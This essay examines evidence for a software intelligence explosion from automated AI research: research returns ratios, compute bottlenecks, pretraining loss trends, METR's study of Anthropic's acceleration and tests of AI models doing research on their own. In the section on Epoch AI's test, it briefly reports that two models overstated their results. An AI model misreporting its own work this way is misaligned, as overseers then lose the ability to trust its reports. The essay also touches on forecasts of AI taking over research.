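Economists instead study how strong the feedback is. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone if AI systems did all the research and the stock of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on the research returns ratio, λ/β.

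The ratio can be estimated from the period when people did the research. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of software efficiency:

(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ/A^β

If this rate has been steady, L^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast. The first grows λ times as fast as research labor, L, and the second grows β times as fast as efficiency, A. Therefore

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labor

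The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Once software does the research, a ratio above 1 means that each doubling of efficiency supplies more than enough extra labor for the next.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Nobody has an equally good record of research effort, so the ratio of efficiency's growth rate to effort's has to be calculated from an assumed rate for effort. If effort doubled every year, the ratio would be 12/8, or 1.5, with a range from 0.9 to 2.4. If it doubled every eight months, the central estimate would be 1.

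Eth and Davidson concluded from this kind of evidence that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation from the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows how much the outcome varies across that range, assuming that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), the number of chips is fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

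| Research returns ratio | Second doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Efficiency becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | about 9,000 years | never |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years | never |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years | after 4.6 years |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 15 months | after 15 months |

Davidson and Houlden also included a ceiling on how efficient software can become. They estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These forecasts are based partly on judgment, and the range for the ratio includes values at which the loop would die out immediately.

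Another weakness is that the estimates are based on human researchers' work on past software. They apply to the future only if ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate. The ratio could fall as software approaches its limits, or it could be higher for AI systems, which might share what they learn more easily than people do.

Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek developed the approach further in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). As Ord describes it, their equation includes the number of chips, C, as well as the efficiency of the software, A:

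dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This equation also shows why fast growth does not prove that a loop has run away. Suppose the ratio is 0.8, so the loop would slow down if the number of chips were fixed. If companies keep adding chips at a constant percentage rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 times that of the chips. With chips doubling every year, efficiency would double every three months. This growth would slow down if chip production did, but an observer could easily mistake it for a runaway loop.

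### Scarce computing power

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A company that added a million AI researchers but no more chips could generate far more proposals than it could test.

Suppose that labor and experiments matter equally, so that doubling both doubles the research done but doubling only one multiplies it by 1.4. If the supply of experiments is fixed, this halves the research returns ratio. Davidson and Houlden's central value falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and the loop slows down instead of accelerating. If labor can't replace experiments at all, the slowdown is greater, because extra researchers would have to wait for chips to run experiments.

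In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labor and computing power can replace each other in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labor easily replaced computing power. In the other, which accounted for experiments having to grow with the size of the best models, the two were complements, so a shortage of either would hold back research. The data covered too few companies and years to show which version was right.

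A defender of the explosion can reply that better software also lets each experiment use less computation, so the same chips can run more experiments. This reply works for experiments of a fixed size, but it fails if the important discoveries appear only in models near the largest size, which keeps growing. The objection therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. A company could test this by checking how often results from small experiments also hold in large ones.

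### The fall in pretraining loss

Past research effort is hard to reconstruct, so some researchers look for a feedback loop in the speed of current progress. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a short piece of text, in a very large body of text. The model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. With loss measured in natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

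In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models on a sample of its own computer code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to 13 of these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

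However, the earlier rate doesn't represent normal progress well. Almost all of the fall in loss before 2026 came in one step, from 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Including this long pause in the average makes the latest quick fall look more exceptional than it was.

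Progress did not stop during the pause. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (IT之家, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
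| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's models improved greatly on the capability score while their loss stayed flat. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score. The date when AI progress accelerated also differs by measure, with 2024 for the capability index and 2026 for the loss.

Part of the bend in the loss curve may come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can change the loss without changing ability. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though thezvi doubts it. The curve could instead understate progress. Some of the text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor at some unknown value above zero, and OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach that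 floor.

A runaway loop should produce a sharp fall, but there is also a good explanation that does not involve a loop. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, using computing power it had previously been unable to exploit. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Since such a backlog of research would have produced much the same curve, the sevenfold acceleration is only weak evidence of a loop.

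### How much AI speeds up AI research

From August to October 2026, METR investigated the cause of an acceleration more directly by studying Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. By that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

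This is the best evidence so far that the loop exists, because it identifies a cause as well as a change of speed, but it is difficult to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR called the 80% figure very uncertain. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration is clear only if the unreleased models are included.

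The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then kept a roughly constant pace. Anthropic's models began to improve faster by a similar factor in late 2025. If Anthropic merely adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, the same change in training roughly doubled the pace once at each company, and AI assistance need not explain either increase.

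The two explanations lead to different predictions for the next year or two. A company that has switched to a better method should keep improving at about the new pace. In a runaway loop, the pace should keep rising, to three times the old rate and then four, without a new method or more chips to explain it. Similarly, the fall in OpenAI's loss should slow once the backlog is used up, unless AI has replaced the backlog as the source of improvement.

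Until then, the Anthropic result should raise the odds of a runaway loop only moderately. Suppose a near-doubling of pace, mostly credited to AI, had a 60% chance of appearing by now if a runaway loop is coming, and a 40% chance if AI remains a useful assistant. Odds of 1 to 4 would then become 1.5 to 4, raising the probability from 20% to 27%. Someone who trusts METR's 80% figure more than nostalgebraist does would raise the probability more.

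In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, known for its "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This forecast depends on the current speed-up and also on the assumption that AI systems will soon take over the parts of research that people still do.

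Researchers' own reports of productivity vary much more. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) also lists estimates of about four times and two times, along with Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code. Adding eight times as much code doesn't mean doing research eight times as fast. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast.

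OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate agrees with METR's result for Anthropic, but the researchers' answers are guesses. Higher staff productivity also does not speed up a project that is waiting for chips.

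### AI systems doing research on their own

A loop without people requires AI systems that can make discoveries, and two tests in 2026 show how far they were from that. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version.

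The best two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved speedups of about 1.5% and 1%, and the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. Humans would have been expected to achieve about 4% for the same money. METR summarizes such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI system and a human produce equal gains. The highest horizon was about $3,300. Below that budget, the AI system produced more than a human for the same money, but its returns diminished faster as spending rose. A runaway loop requires AI systems whose returns stay high when companies spend millions of dollars.

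In October 2026, Epoch AI set a harder task, asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed method they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

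The tests are strong evidence that AI systems could not yet run the loop by themselves, because systems that could would be very unlikely to do so poorly. The tests are much weaker evidence about what happens later. In models such as Moravec's, machines contribute little until shortly before they take over, so AI systems would do badly at this stage even if a runaway loop were two years away.

OpenAI's agents also handle some research tasks well but still depend on people for others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If people must still do a fixed part of each research project, the time they take limits how much agents can speed up the project.

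### What growth over a finite range can show

Better tests would reduce the noise in these measurements, but Ord argues that no series of measurements could confirm or rule out growth to infinity unless people first assume a functional form. Growth reaches infinity by a finite date only if the times needed for every gain from the present level onward add up to a finite total. The observed part of that sum is always finite, so whether the total is finite depends entirely on growth beyond the last measurement, however fast or slow growth was before it.

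His example of growth rates of 10%, 20% and then 30% a month illustrates the problem. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, then after t months

dA/dt = 0.1tA

The solution, starting from A = 1, is A = exp(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite.

Other curves fit the same three months almost as well. In the table, the first quantity follows Ord's pattern. The second follows it for three months and then grows at a constant 30% a month. The third is (4/(4 − t))^0.3, a power of a hyperbola, whose growth rate is 10% after one month, 15% after two and 30% after three.

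| Month | Growth rate keeps rising | Growth rate stays at 30% | Power of a hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 2.23 | 2.12 | no value |
| 12 | 1,339 | 23 | no value |
| 24 | 3.2 trillion | 854 | no value |

For three months the quantities differ by at most 4%, which is far less than the error in any measure of AI ability. Only one of them ever becomes infinite, and it does so a month later.

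Ord thinks measurements can still provide evidence for an explosion if doubling A more than doubles the speed of progress over some range, and evidence against one if it less than doubles it. This evidence is limited because a small error near the border between the two cases changes the long-run result completely. He also suggests tracking how the strength of the feedback changes over time, since a ratio that falls from 1.5 to 1.2 as software improves has different implications from one that stays at 1.2.

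His result limits tests of a mathematical singularity more than tests of the singularity claim. A finite set of measurements can refute a forecast that AI systems will become a hundred times more efficient within two years, because the forecast covers a finite range. A mathematical singularity is harder to test because nobody can observe whether a quantity would eventually have passed every finite level.

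### Research budgets and generation times

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how they conduct research as well as what their models can do. One indicator is capital's share of spending on AI research, which should rise toward 100% as computers replace paid researchers, much as capital's share of national income does in Nordhaus's model. Another is how researchers divide their time, since people who once wrote code might now mostly check it.

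Capital's share could also rise because chips became expensive or companies ran bigger experiments, so it needs to be read together with the other indicators. Some of the data already exist. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI services a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, similar to a high salary. Heavy use shows that researchers value the agents, but use would probably grow that fast whether AI was about to take over the research or was only a popular tool.

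Generation time is worth tracking because growth rates alone don't determine it. If an AI system becomes a thousand times more capable in a year, it may have gone through two generations that each brought a 32-fold gain, or twelve that each brought a 1.8-fold gain. With two generations, people have six months to study each system before it helps to build the next, but each new system brings a much larger gain than it would with twelve, when people have only a month. Only the twelve-generation case suggests that the generation time may be falling toward zero, which a mathematical singularity requires.

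gw reports outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs, and infers that five or six months passed between the OpenAI model that began the recent fall in loss and GPT-6.2. Release dates alone are a poor guide, because companies can overlap training runs or release several models built from the same one. The relevant interval runs from the day when a model starts doing useful research to the day when a successor trained with its help does the same.

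Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that make each training run slightly faster than the last, though they did not suggest that this could continue forever. If a company's generation time fell from six months to three and then to one, with equally large gains each time, that would be much better evidence of a runaway loop than a steep line on a benchmark chart. Shorter generations with shrinking gains would more likely mean that the company was releasing its improvements in smaller pieces.
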